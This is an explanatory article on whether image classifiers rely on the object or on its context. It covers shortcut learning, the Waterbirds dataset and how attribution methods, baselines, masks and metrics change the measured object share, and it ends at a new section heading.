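# Measuring whether a classifier relies on the object or its context: attribution shares and behavioural tests

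## What it means for a classifier to rely on an object or its context

An image classifier is a computer program that takes a picture and returns a label, usually with a numerical score for every label it can give. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which learn the task from labelled examples rather than from hand-written rules. Suppose such a network receives a photograph of a gull over the sea and correctly returns "waterbird". Gulls in photographs mostly have water behind them, so the network could have learned to recognise the gull, the water, or some mixture of the two, and the correct label doesn't show which.

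The difference shows when the gull appears in a wood. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built the Waterbirds dataset around this case in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). They pasted cut-out photographs of birds onto scenes of water or land, so that 95% of the waterbirds in the training images had water behind them and 95% of the landbirds had land. A standard network reached 97.3% accuracy on test images weighted to match the training mixture, but only 60.0% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and scene. Researchers still use the dataset. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026), for example, includes a Waterbirds prompt for a vision-language model (a network that answers questions about pictures), with an instruction to ignore the background.

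There are two ways to find out what a network used in a picture. Attribution computes how much each part of the unchanged picture contributed to the output. A behavioural test changes the picture and records how the network's labels or accuracy change. Whether the two are interchangeable depends first on what "used" means.

### Regions, maps and shortcuts

The object region is the part of the input that contains the thing the label names, in this case the pixels of the gull. A mask usually defines this region by marking every pixel as inside or outside it. The context region is everything outside the object region, such as the sea, the sky or a passing boat. Many papers call the two regions foreground and background.

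An object mask is a convenient way to divide an image, but context in the ordinary sense is not limited to the pixels outside the mask. Adhikari and Mopuri (2024), in *Lost in Context*, count as context any information that is not part of the object's appearance, including lighting and spatial arrangement. Bomatter, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *When Pigs Fly*, rendered household scenes in which objects float without support, sit in unlikely places, or appear at two to four times their normal size. An oversized mug violates its context because its size is wrong relative to its surroundings, even though no pixel outside the mug is wrong.

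An attribution map assigns each input feature (for images, each pixel or patch) a score for its contribution to one chosen output of the model. The maps for "waterbird" and "landbird" can therefore differ on the same photograph of a gull. Attribution mass is the sum of the scores over a region, and anyone who reports it has to state how they treated negative scores. Dividing the mass on the gull by the total gives the object share, and the remaining fraction is the context share.

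A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not under the conditions of interest. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes shortcuts from overfitting. An overfitting feature works on the training images but fails on new images from the same source, whereas a shortcut works on both and fails only on images from elsewhere. For example, a network may recognise cows on grass but miss a cow on a beach. A held-out test set from the same source as the training images therefore reveals overfitting but not shortcuts.

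Context robustness, finally, is the degree to which accuracy holds when the context changes and the object does not.

### Three meanings of "reliance"

The statement that a classifier relied on the water can mean that the water contributed to the score for this photograph, or that it was necessary, so that removing it would change the label. Contribution and necessity are both properties of a single prediction. The statement can also mean that the classifier has low context robustness over a whole collection of images, so that its accuracy would fall on photographs whose contexts differ from those in training.

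A made-up example shows the differences. Each classifier adds a score for the bird to a score for the context, and returns "waterbird" if the total is above zero and "landbird" otherwise. A blanked-out region adds zero to the total.

| Case | Bird | Water | Forest | Total over water | Total with context blanked | Total over forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A, clear gull | +3 | +1 | −1 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
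| Classifier A, blurred gull | −0.5 | +1 | −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| Classifier B, clear gull | +2 | 0 | −3 | 2 | 2 | −1 |

When classifier A labels a clear gull, the water contributes a quarter of the total but is not necessary, because the label stays the same when the water is blanked out or replaced with forest. The water becomes necessary when the gull is blurred. But if only one photograph in a hundred is that blurred and all the other birds are clear, moving every bird to a mismatched scene lowers classifier A's accuracy by at most about one percentage point, so its context robustness is still high.

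When classifier B is given a photograph of a gull over the sea, its whole score comes from the gull, so the object share is 100% and blanking the water changes nothing. Yet it mislabels every clearly visible gull in a forest, because it counts trees as strong evidence for a landbird. Someone who used attribution maps or blanking only on typical photographs of gulls would not find this problem.

In these additive classifiers, necessity implies contribution, because removing a region that adds nothing cannot change the total. Real networks are not additive, so the effect of the water can depend on what is in front of it, and an attribution method has to divide the joint effect by some convention. In an example from Adhikari and Mopuri, the predictions of a standard network, ResNet50, for an image of a sofa lean towards the surroundings ("lakeside", "coast"), while the map for the top prediction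 highlights the sofa. They picked the image as an illustration, so it shows that such a mismatch can happen but not how often.

The different meanings of reliance can also give different results when measured on real networks. *Noise or Signal* (Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues, 2020) estimated that networks trained on ordinary photographs needed the context for a correct label on about 35% of test images, which is a finding about necessity. It also found that more accurate networks tended to be better at guessing the class from the context alone, and were more robust when the context was misleading. So a network that can extract more information from the context does not necessarily make more errors when the context changes.

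### Other properties called robustness

Papers also use the word "robustness" for at least two properties that don't involve placing the object in a new context. Robustness to adversarial perturbations concerns tiny changes, often invisible to people, that an attacker computes to make a particular network fail. Robustness to common corruptions concerns noise, blur, fog and similar damage, usually to the whole picture. ImageNet-C, a standard benchmark, applies 15 kinds of corruption.

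A network can gain one kind of robustness without the others. Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, collected object masks for roughly 26,000 images and measured accuracy with random noise added to either the object or the context. The mean of the two accuracies measures general robustness to noise. Relative foreground sensitivity (RFS) is the gap between them divided by the largest gap possible at that mean, so a high value means that noise on the object lowers accuracy more than noise on the context. Adversarial training, which uses perturbed images to make a network robust to small perturbations, lowered RFS in ResNets. The networks had become more sensitive to the context relative to the object, which surprised the researchers.

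Xiao and colleagues used a different test and got a compatible result. Training against small perturbations (adversarial training) did not shrink the accuracy gap between objects on scenes from their own class and objects on random scenes. Xiao and colleagues swapped scenes where the other group added noise, so the agreement is stronger evidence than either result alone. It would be rash to assume that an adversarially trained classifier ignores the background.

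Adding noise to the context also differs from replacing it. In Adhikari and Mopuri's tests on ResNet50, replacing or deleting the context lowered accuracy by 10.0 percentage points on average, while corrupting it with fog, snow, blur, noise or pixelation lowered it by 2.5. A corrupted context can still be recognisable, as a sea is in fog. RFS therefore measures something narrower than context robustness, although both concern the same region.

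The word "adversarial" can also mislead. Xiao and colleagues use "adversarial backgrounds" to mean ordinary scenes, chosen to be the most damaging for each object. With these backgrounds, they could fool a network on 87.5% of the objects. This result measures context robustness in the worst case.

### When context is fair evidence

People constantly use context too, and in some conditions they recognise little without it, so using context is not in itself a fault. In *Putting visual object recognition in context*, Zhang, Tseng and Kreiman (2019) showed volunteers a photograph for a fifth of a second and asked them to type the name of a marked object. For objects of 16 to 32 pixels, accuracy was 14% when volunteers saw little more than the object, and 4.7 times as high when they saw the full photograph. For objects about ten times as wide, the ratio was only 1.1, because most people could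 recognise the object without the context.

The same volunteers found it harder to name objects pasted into a scene from another category than objects with almost no scene at all. Moderately blurring the context did not reduce its benefit, which is another reason to distrust mild corruption as a test of whether context matters.

Psychologists have argued over how solid such effects are. Markov and Võ (2025), in *Scene consistency enhances state representations of real-world objects*, report that early studies used line drawings and forced choices, and that later researchers had trouble replicating them. The effects have held up in better-controlled work. Munneke, Brentari and Peelen (2013), in *The influence of scene context on object recognition*, found that people name objects better in fitting scenes, such as a sandcastle on a beach rather than a football field, and ruled out simple overlap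 in shape or visual features as the explanation. According to *How context changes the neural basis of perception and language*, even objects that nobody could recognise in isolation become easy to recognise in their scene. *Context in object detection* (2025) adds that the surroundings help to fill in the missing parts of partly hidden objects.

A sensible classifier might therefore lean on context only when the object is unclear. Bomatter and colleagues built one that does this explicitly. It makes one prediction from the object alone, *y*ₜ, and another from object and context together, *y*ₜ,c. It then estimates a confidence *p* between 0 and 1 for the object-only prediction and returns the weighted average

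*y* = *p* · *y*ₜ + (1 − *p*) · *y*ₜ,c.

A clear mug gives a *p* near 1, and the kitchen around it has little effect on the network's output. The kitchen has a large effect when the object is only a smudge on a worktop, which gives a low *p*. A single figure for this network's reliance on context therefore averages over very different cases.

Context is legitimate evidence if its association with the class still holds where people will use the classifier; otherwise it is a shortcut. Geirhos and colleagues describe a network that appeared to detect pneumonia in X-ray scans but had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan. The association held in the training hospitals but failed in new ones. By contrast, *Measuring the Effect of Background on Classification and Feature Importance* (Sielemann, Barner and colleagues, 2025) uses German road signs in its experiments.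 Signs warning of wildlife mostly stand on rural roads, and signs warning of children mostly stand in towns. A network that uses trees in the background has therefore learned a real regularity, which will usually help it on German roads.

Inspecting pixels cannot settle which of these a given context is, because the answer depends on where the classifier will run and what its users want from it. Sielemann and colleagues call the question debatable for real-world data, which seems right. When Xiao and colleagues suppressed context by training a network on objects with random scenes, the network became much more robust to changed contexts but less accurate on ordinary photographs.

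### The inference from maps to soundness

People often use attribution maps to judge a classifier as well as to describe single predictions. They take attribution on the object as a sign that the classifier is sound, and attribution on the context as a sign of overfitting. Sielemann and colleagues describe this as the usual reading of such maps and point out that nobody had tested it systematically.

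Using an attribution map to judge whether a classifier will work in new conditions depends on three assumptions. The map must show contributions correctly. Contributions on typical photographs must predict accuracy in unfamiliar contexts, which they do not for classifier B. Shortcuts must lie in the context region, and the object region must contain only features that will carry over to new conditions.

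That last assumption fails in a well-known case. Geirhos and colleagues show that standard networks label a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin texture as "elephant". The texture is on the animal, so any careful annotator's mask would include it. An attribution map could therefore place all of its mass on the object even though the network is using a shortcut.

"Overfitting" is also a poor term for reliance on context. A network that uses the sea to recognise gulls may do very well on new photographs from the same source, so its fault, if it has one, is what Geirhos and colleagues call a shortcut.

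Attribution to the context can have causes other than an association between scene and label. In the road-sign experiments, the context share rose when signs appeared in their typical surroundings during training, as expected if the networks had learned such an association. But the share was also higher for networks trained to distinguish signs of several shapes than for networks trained on a single shape. Sielemann and colleagues suggest that a sign's outline is useful evidence when shapes vary, and a network can find the outline only by comparing the sign with its background.

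## How to compute the share of attribution that falls on the object

The context shares in the road-sign experiments, like every object share in the literature, are ratios that depend on several choices: which output of the network to explain, which attribution method to use, what baseline to compare the picture with, where the mask comes from, and how to handle negative scores. Published shares that look comparable often differ in two or three of these choices.

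### Choosing the output to explain

An attribution map explains the score for only one class, so the first step is to pick the class. The true and predicted classes differ only when the network mislabels the picture, for example by calling a landbird over a lake a "waterbird". In that case, the map for "waterbird" shows what produced the mistake, which may well be the lake. The map for "landbird" shows the evidence for the correct answer, and most of that is probably on the bird.

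Studies differ in which class they explain. Adhikari and Mopuri explained the top prediction for every image. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, also explained the predicted answer, but used only correct answers to choose their methods' settings. Their images are computer-rendered scenes of spheres, cubes and cylinders on a grey surface, each paired with a question such as what colour the small sphere is. The network classifies each question and image into one of 28 answers, and the object region is the object the question asks about. Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, study CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a piece of text. They explain the true class by default and the predicted class when they diagnose errors.

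There is also a choice between logit and probability. A logit is the raw score *z* for a class. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities,

*p*(class) = exp(*z*(class)) / sum of exp(*z*) over all classes,

so each probability depends on all the logits. Suppose a network has two classes and its logits for a gull over the sea are simple sums:

| Output | Bird | Water | Object share |
|---|---|---|---|
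| Waterbird logit | 4 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Landbird logit | 3 | −1 | 1.50 |
| Waterbird logit minus landbird logit | 1 | 2 | 0.33 |

For two classes, the gradient of the waterbird probability equals *p*(1 − *p*) times the gradient of the difference between the logits. That factor is the same for every pixel and cancels in the division, so a gradient-based share for the probability is 0.33, not the 0.80 found for the waterbird logit. The logit's share is higher because it includes features common to birds of any kind, whereas the difference between the two classes depends mostly on the water.

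Most attribution methods leave out the final activation and explain the logit (Koenen and Wright, 2024, *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*). That is a reasonable default, but on a two-class dataset such as Waterbirds, the difference between the logits decides the label, so it seems the better output to explain when measuring reliance on context.

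### Gradients and the baseline

A small formula helps to compare the methods. Let *o* be the strength of the object and *c* the strength of the context, each 0 when blanked out and 1 when fully visible, and let the network's score be

*f* = 2*o* + *c* + 2*oc*.

Suppose the object alone scores 2, the context alone scores 1, and the two together score 5. The extra 2 is a joint effect, and attribution methods differ in how they divide it between the object and the context.

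The simplest map is the gradient of the score with respect to each pixel, *R*ᵢ = ∂*f*/∂*x*ᵢ. One backward pass through the network computes all the values. In the small formula, the gradients at the full picture are 2 + 2*c* = 4 for the object and 1 + 2*o* = 3 for the context, so the object share is 4/7, or 0.57.

A gradient is the rate at which the score would change if the pixel changed slightly. A gradient-based object share therefore compares how sensitive the score is to the object and to the context, not how much each region contributed to it. Koenen and Wright trained a network on a made-up outcome, *X*₁ + *X*₂ + *X*₃² + *X*₄ plus noise. The gradient for *X*₁ was close to 1 in every test case, whatever the value of *X*₁. In the same simulations, gradients were very good at separating the features that mattered from those that didn't, but they did not track how much each feature contributed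 to a given prediction.

Multiplying the gradient at each pixel by the pixel's value gives gradient × input, which approximates the pixel's contribution relative to an all-zero input. The result is exact for a linear model. The approximation gets worse as the network becomes less linear, because it uses the gradient at the image for the whole path from zero to that image.

Integrated gradients deals with this by averaging the gradient along a straight path from a baseline image *x*′ to the actual image *x*:

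*R*ᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ [∂*f*/∂*x*ᵢ at *x*′ + *α*(*x* − *x*′)] d*α*

A program approximates the integral by adding up gradients at many steps. The scores must sum to *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′), a property called completeness, so comparing the two values shows whether the program used enough steps. Arras and colleagues started at 300 steps per image and used up to 30,000 to bring the error below 1%. In the small formula, the path from a blank picture gives the object a score of 3 and the context a score of 2, so the object's share is 3/5 = 0.60.

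The factor (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) has an awkward consequence. A pixel that equals the baseline gets a score of exactly zero, however the network uses it. With a black baseline, a black cormorant gets almost no credit, while the bright sky behind it can get plenty. (An all-zero baseline is black only if the pixel values start at zero. Many programs centre the values first, and zero is then an average colour.)

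In the CLEVR-XAI scenes, integrated gradients put 0.27 of the attribution on the right object with a black baseline, and 0.71 with the average colour of the training images as the baseline. The surface behind the objects is grey, which is far from black but close to the average colour, so the average-colour baseline gives the context almost no attribution. That is correct in these scenes, because the surface carries no information, but the surface would have received little attribution even if the network had relied on it.

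Koenen and Wright describe choosing a baseline as choosing which question to ask. In their simulation, *X*₂ has an average of 2. Its attribution averages about 2 with a baseline of zero, but centres on zero when the baseline is the average, so a typical value of *X*₂ receives no attribution. Similarly, in a picture of a gull over an ordinary sea, the sea receives little attribution if the baseline already contains something like it.

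### Grad-CAM and its coarse grid

Grad-CAM works on the last convolutional layer instead of the pixels. This layer holds a set of feature maps, which are coarse grids that record how strongly the network's learned filters respond at each position. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the score over each feature map *A*ₖ to get one weight *w*ₖ per map. It then adds the maps together with these weights and sets negative totals to zero:

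*H* = max(0, *w*₁*A*₁ + *w*₂*A*₂ + …)

Finally, it interpolates the grid *H* to the size of the image. Because the negative totals are gone, you can't compute a signed share, and the result doesn't show context that counts against the class.

Grad-CAM's coarse grid can distort the object share. In ResNet50 with the usual 224-pixel input, the last convolutional layer is 7 cells wide, so each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels, and interpolation spreads its score further. Attribution that belongs to the edge of an object therefore spills onto the context. As an extreme example, suppose a picture of 4 by 4 pixels has a 2-by-2 object in the centre, and the Grad-CAM grid has four cells, each covering one corner. Every cell then contains one object pixel and three context pixels. If the program copies each cell's score to its four pixels, the object share is 0.25 whatever the scores are.

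In CLEVR-XAI, Grad-CAM spilled most of its attribution outside the right object, which received a share of only 0.09. When Arras and colleagues kept only objects of more than 1,000 pixels, the share rose to 0.29. On these large objects, 55% of the highest-scoring places were on the object, so Grad-CAM's highest scores were often in roughly the right area, but its attribution spread far around the object. A network that answers questions about small shapes is a hard case for Grad-CAM, and the 0.09 should not be applied to photographs in which one dog fills the frame. Arras and colleagues also had to discard some pictures for which the whole map was zero.

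Adhikari and Mopuri used Grad-CAM and four other methods, including two related ones, Grad-CAM++ and Score-CAM. Grad-CAM++ computes the weights from a weighted average of the gradients. Score-CAM uses no gradients. It masks the image with each feature map in turn and uses the resulting class score as that map's weight. Both methods still start from a late layer's feature maps, so better weights do not stop attribution from spilling across the object's boundary.

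### Occlusion and Shapley values

An occlusion map comes from covering one patch of the picture at a time and recording how far the score falls:

*R*(patch) = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* with the patch replaced)

Covering parts of the picture resembles a behavioural test because it changes the picture, but the result is still a map of scores for one prediction. In the small formula, covering the object lowers the score from 5 to 1, and covering the context lowers it from 5 to 2. The drops of 4 and 3 add up to 7, more than the whole score, because both include the joint effect. The drops can also add up to less than the whole score. If a picture contains two gulls and either is enough for the label, covering just one of them changes nothing, so both get a score of zero.

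The size of the patch limits the sharpness of the map, much as the grid does in Grad-CAM. The content that replaces the patch serves as the baseline. Agarwal and colleagues object that black patches, noise and blur each give different and often unstable explanations. Arras and colleagues add that a picture with a hole in it is unlike the training data, so the network may respond to the hole.

Shapley values, which come from game theory, avoid the double counting. The Shapley value of a region is the average change in the score when that region appears, over every order in which the regions could appear. For *n* regions,

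*φ*ᵢ = sum over all sets *S* without *i* of [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] · [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ]

where *v*(*S*) is the score when only the regions in *S* are visible. In the small formula, the object adds 2 if it comes first and 4 if it comes after the context, so its value is 3. The context adds 1 or 3, so its value is 2. The values sum to 5, and the object share is 0.60.

| Method | Object | Context | Object share |
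|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, or gradient × input | 4 | 3 | 0.57 |
| Occlusion of each region | 4 | 3 | 0.57 |
| Shapley values, blank baseline | 3 | 2 | 0.60 |
| Integrated gradients, blank baseline | 3 | 2 | 0.60 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline with context at half strength | 3.5 | 1 | 0.78 |

The last row uses a baseline that removes the object but keeps half of the context, as a blurred picture might. Changing the baseline moves the share by 0.18, compared with 0.03 for changing the method.

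A single invented formula can't show how real networks behave, but Koenen and Wright came to a similar view from simulations with hundreds of trained networks. When they centred and scaled the data in the usual way, most methods other than plain gradients agreed closely with the known contributions. They attribute the remaining disagreement mainly to baselines. However, their data were tables with independent features and no interactions, which are very different from photographs.

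Computing exact Shapley values for individual pixels is infeasible because the number of pixel subsets doubles with each added pixel. Methods such as DeepSHAP and expected gradients approximate these values by averaging over many baselines drawn from the training data. The scores divide the difference between the prediction for the image and the average prediction among the pixels. Adhikari and Mopuri excluded SHAP, the best-known family of such approximations, because it does not produce smooth maps for images.

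Someone who only needs the object share can compute it without an attribution map. If the object and the context are treated as the only two regions, four evaluations of the network give their exact Shapley values: one each on a blank picture, the object alone, the context alone, and the full picture. One still has to choose what to put in the blank areas.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the score at the output and hands it backwards through the network, one layer at a time, until it reaches the pixels. Each unit passes its relevance to the units that fed it. Under the *ε*-rule, unit *i* receives from unit *j* the amount

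*R*ⱼ · *z*ᵢ*w*ᵢⱼ / (*z*ⱼ + *ε* · sign(*z*ⱼ))

where *z*ᵢ*w*ᵢⱼ is what unit *i* contributed to unit *j*, *z*ⱼ is the total that unit *j* received, and *ε* is a small number that prevents division by zero. Another common rule, *α*₁*β*₀, counts only the positive contributions and ignores the rest.

If a unit with a relevance of 2 to redistribute receives +3 from the object and −1 from the context, the *ε*-rule assigns 3 to the object and −1 to the context (ignoring the tiny *ε*). The *α*₁*β*₀ rule assigns all 2 to the object. On absolute scores, the object share is 0.75 under the *ε*-rule and 1.00 under the *α*₁*β*₀ rule. For classifier B, in which trees are evidence against "waterbird", the *α*₁*β*₀ rule would assign no relevance to the trees, even in a picture of a gull in a forest.

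In CLEVR-XAI, LRP with the *α*₁*β*₀ rule in the hidden layers and a special rule for the input pixels put 0.85 of the attribution on the right object, the highest share among the ten methods. LRP did very poorly with the *ε*-rule in every layer. Koenen and Wright found almost the reverse on tabular data, where rules that weight positive and negative relevance unequally tracked the true contributions badly.

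The two results are compatible because CLEVR-XAI tests whether a method puts positive scores in the right place, while the simulations test whether it gets the size and sign of each contribution right. For ReLU networks (which set negative signals to zero between layers), the *ε*-rule with *ε* = 0 gives the same scores as gradient × input, which also did badly in CLEVR-XAI, at 0.43.

Arras and colleagues chose the best settings for each method using the same images on which they report the scores, so all these figures are best cases. In ordinary use, there is no known right answer to tune the settings against.

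### Where the mask comes from

The best masks are drawn by hand around the object, and ImageNet-S has them for 919 of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. For other images, people use software. Agarwal and colleagues use GroundedSAM, which outlines whatever a text prompt describes. On 12,419 ImageNet-S images, its masks had an average intersection over union (a measure of overlap, defined below) of 0.93 with the hand-drawn ones.

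That is good agreement, but the prompt also affects the result. Agarwal and colleagues prompt with the class name and "foreground objects", so a distracting bucket, for example, becomes part of the foreground. This makes sense for separating scenery from things, which is their purpose. But when the object region is defined as the thing the label names, the bucket is context, and the same map would yield a lower object share.

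Rectangular boxes are easier to obtain than exact object outlines but less accurate, because they also include background, such as much of the water around a heron. Szandała and Maciejewski (2021), in *Automated Method for Evaluating Neural Network's Attention Focus*, ran an object detector over each picture and divided the sum of the Grad-CAM scores inside the detected box by the total for the picture. If the detector found several objects, they kept the highest ratio, which pushes the share up.

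In a network trained on nine classes, the average share of attribution on the object was 85% for dogs and 28% for snowboards, and the attribution maps suggested that the network was recognising snowboards by the sky. For a network with all the ImageNet classes, many of the lowest shares were artefacts, because seashores and valleys have no object to box and the detector had not been trained to recognise bell cotes. In one picture, the detector boxed a hiker while the network's attribution correctly fell on the valley.

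The low values were still useful. The black-and-gold garden spider had a share of 11%, even though the box around the spider was sensible, and most of the attribution fell on its web. Szandała and Maciejewski pasted a deer's head onto a picture of a web, and the network labelled the result as that spider. This is only one composite picture, but it is the right kind of follow-up to a suspicious share.

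Even with a perfect outline, the object share depends on other choices. The CLEVR-XAI masks exclude shadows, although a network could use a shadow to work out an object's shape. The mask must also be cropped and resized in the same way as the image. The choice of images changes the average too, because a close-up that is nearly all object gets a high object share from almost any map. Adhikari and Mopuri kept only images with more than 30% context pixels, which removed 11% of one dataset and 18% of the other.

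### Negative scores and colour channels

Gradients, integrated gradients and LRP with the *ε*-rule produce negative scores. These mark pixels that count against the chosen class, except with plain gradients, where the sign only gives the direction in which the class score would change. There are three usual ways to handle negative scores. Keeping the signs lets positive and negative scores cancel, which suits a measure of net contribution, but the share can then exceed 1 or fall below 0 when the totals for the object and the context have opposite signs. Dropping the negative scores leaves only the evidence for the class. Taking absolute values measures total influence, counting evidence for and against the class equally. The formula in Adhikari and Mopuri's paper contains no step for signs, so the share depends on whatever scores the attribution method outputs.

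For colour pictures, many methods give a score to each of a pixel's red, green and blue channels, and these must be combined into one score per pixel. If the three scores are 3, −3 and 0, their sum is 0, the sum of their absolute values is 6, and the sum of their squares is 18. Arras and colleagues found no consensus on how to combine the scores and tried ten versions. Summing the squares mostly gave the highest object shares, while taking the largest absolute channel score gave the best rankings. Squaring gives more weight to a few very high scores than to many moderate ones, so a share from squared scores is not comparable with one from plain sums.

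### Scoring the map against the mask

The following made-up map has 16 pixels. The object region is the four pixels in bold.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Row 2 | 3 | **5** | **3** | −1 |
| Row 3 | 0 | **2** | **−2** | 1 |
| Row 4 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 |

The formula for the object share is

object share = (sum of scores in the object region) / (sum of all scores)

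For the same network, the object's share depends on how negative scores are treated. Keeping the signs gives the object 8 of a total of 10, a share of 0.80. Counting only the positive scores gives 10 of 15, or 0.67, and using absolute scores gives 12 of 20, or 0.60.

This fraction has several names. Arras and colleagues introduced it as relevance mass accuracy, Szandała and Maciejewski called it a fit metric, and Adhikari and Mopuri called it volume attribution. The name "energy-based pointing game" comes from the paper that introduced Score-CAM, which used bounding boxes for the object region.

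The purposes of these measures differ more than their formulas. Arras and colleagues assume that the network uses the right object and treat a low share as a fault in the attribution method, whereas the others assume that the method is sound and treat a low share as a fault in the network. On an ordinary photograph, a low share could have either cause, and the share alone doesn't show which.

Rank accuracy, also from Arras and colleagues, ignores the size of the scores and uses only their order. If the object region has *K* pixels, then

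rank accuracy = (number of the *K* highest-scoring pixels that lie in the object region) / *K*

The four highest scores in the example are 5, 3, 3 and 2. Three of them are on the object, so the rank accuracy is 0.75. A few extreme scores can dominate an object share but not a ranking, and in CLEVR-XAI the rank accuracies varied less from picture to picture than the object shares did. Rank accuracy can depend on how the program breaks ties. With absolute values, three pixels in the example tie for fourth place, two on the object and one off it, so the result is either 0.75 or 0.50.

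The pointing game is cruder still. It counts a hit if the single highest-scoring pixel lies on the object:

pointing game accuracy = hits / number of pictures

The example is a hit. Arras and colleagues credit this test to the paper that introduced excitation backpropagation, a method equivalent to LRP with the *α*₁*β*₀ rule in every layer. They also warn that always pointing at the centre of the picture scores well, because photographers tend to put the object there.

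Intersection over union (IoU) comes from object localisation, where researchers used attribution maps as a cheap way to find objects. One first turns the map into a set *T* of highlighted pixels and then computes

IoU = (number of pixels in both *T* and the object region) / (number of pixels in either)

If *T* is the top four pixels of the example, three are on the object and the union of *T* and the object has five pixels, so the IoU is 0.60. If *T* is every pixel above half the maximum, it contains the pixels with values 5, 3 and 3, two of which are on the object. The union still has five pixels, so the IoU is 0.40. Any report of the IoU should therefore include the threshold.

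Arras and colleagues criticise IoU because it rewards a map for covering the whole object, even though a network may need only a part of it, such as a beak. Of their own two measures, only the object share avoids this fault, though they present both as free of it. The object share is 1 if all the attribution is on the beak, but rank accuracy reaches 1 only when the top *K* pixels fill the object exactly. When *T* is the top *K* pixels, a rank accuracy of *r* corresponds to an IoU of *r*/(2 − *r*). This matches the example, where a rank accuracy of 0.75 goes with an IoU of 0.75/1.25 = 0.60.

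IoU also gives odd results when the map's IoU with the object is compared to its IoU with the context, as Agarwal and colleagues do to sort errors into foreground-driven and background-driven. Suppose the object fills 20 of an image's 196 patches, and the map highlights 4 patches on the object and 16 on the context. The IoU with the object is 4/36, or 0.11, and the IoU with the context is 16/180, or 0.09. If the larger IoU decides, this error counts as foreground-driven even though four fifths of the highlighted area is context. The effect is stronger for smaller objects.

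The density ratio, finally, corrects for the size of the regions by comparing the attribution per pixel:

density ratio = (mean score in the object region) / (mean score in the context region)

The density ratio equals *s*(1 − *a*) / [*a*(1 − *s*)], where *s* is the object share and *a* is the fraction of the picture that the object fills. A map with the same positive score everywhere has a density ratio of 1 and an object share of *a*. In the example, the object fills a quarter of the picture, so the expected object share for a map with no information about location is 0.25.

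| Measure on the example map | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Object share, signed | 8/10 | 0.80 |
| Object share, positive scores | 10/15 | 0.67 |
| Object share, absolute scores | 12/20 | 0.60 |
| Object share, squared scores | 42/58 | 0.72 |
| Rank accuracy | 3/4 | 0.75 |
| IoU, top four pixels | 3/5 | 0.60 |
| IoU, above half the maximum | 2/5 | 0.40 |
| Density ratio, signed | 2 ÷ (2/12) | 12 |
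| Density ratio, positive scores | 2.5 ÷ (5/12) | 6 |
| Density ratio, absolute scores | 3 ÷ (8/12) | 4.5 |

The example also shows why the agreement Koenen and Wright found between methods is only limited evidence that the methods give similar object shares. They measured agreement with correlations, which don't change when a constant is added to a feature's scores. Adding 1 to every score in the example leaves the old and new maps perfectly correlated, but the signed object share falls from 0.80 to 12/26, or 0.46.

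### Two methods on Waterbirds

The supplement to the 2026 conference version of *Concept Regions Matter* compares two methods on the same Waterbirds pictures, all of which CLIP misclassified. With GroundedSAM masks, the mean background attention was 0.164 for one method and 0.042 for the other, a difference of almost a factor of four.

Concept Cluster Importance (CCI), Agarwal and colleagues' own method, gives the higher figure. CLIP cuts a picture into patches and computes an embedding, a list of numbers, for each. CCI sorts the patches into seven clusters with similar embeddings, so patches showing the same thing, such as water or feathers, tend to be grouped together. It then blocks the network's attention to one cluster at a time and records how much the match between picture and text drops. A cluster's weight is its drop divided by the sum of all the drops. CCI is a form of occlusion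 that blocks attention to clusters instead of painting square patches grey.

The other method is TextSpan, from Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*. It splits CLIP's description of the picture into the direct contributions of individual patches and attention heads (the components that move information between patches), without blocking anything. Water might influence the result only by changing how the network processes the bird. Blocking the water with CCI would reveal that influence, at least if the blocking starts early enough, but TextSpan would not count it as a direct contribution of the water. So the methods will probably disagree somewhat even if both work as intended.

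Agarwal and colleagues take the higher figure as evidence that CCI is better at exposing reliance on the background. This assumes that the background caused the mistakes, which has some support on Waterbirds. When Gandelsman and colleagues removed the direct contributions of selected attention heads, the association between background and predicted class weakened, so CLIP does use the background in this dataset. But this result doesn't show how much of each mistake is due to the background, and a method that spread attribution at random would also get a higher background figure than one that confined it to the bird.

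Agarwal and colleagues also don't say which class the maps explain. Their main paper uses the true class for most maps and the predicted class for errors. They don't say whether "mean background attention" is the fraction of attribution that falls on the background or the average score of a background pixel. If it is the fraction, both methods place most of the attribution on the bird, even in pictures that CLIP got wrong. If it is the average score, the factor of four could partly reflect the different scales of the two maps.

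That difference is large for CCI because every patch in a cluster receives the cluster's full weight. Suppose a picture has only two clusters, a bird of 20 patches with a weight of 0.8 and water of 176 patches with a weight of 0.2. By weight, the bird has 80% of the importance. Summed over the map, the bird has 20 × 0.8 = 16 and the water has 176 × 0.2 = 35.2, so the object share is 0.31. The average background patch scores 0.2.

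The descriptions of the blocking step also conflict. In the 2025 version of the main paper, CCI blocks a cluster in every layer of the network. According to the supplement, it does so only in the final block, which makes it 3.5 times as fast as TextSpan. By the final block, the patches have already exchanged information, so the bird's patches may contain information about the water around them. Blocking the water that late would leave this information in place and make the context look less important than it was.

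A like-for-like comparison would use both methods to explain the same class, treat negative scores the same way, and divide each map by its own total before applying the mask.

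## How ratios of attribution mislead

Dividing an attribution map by its total puts two methods on the same scale, but the resulting fraction can change even when the quantity of interest does not. The object share has several faults of this kind. They come from the arithmetic, so they would remain even if the attribution map were perfect.

### The size of the object

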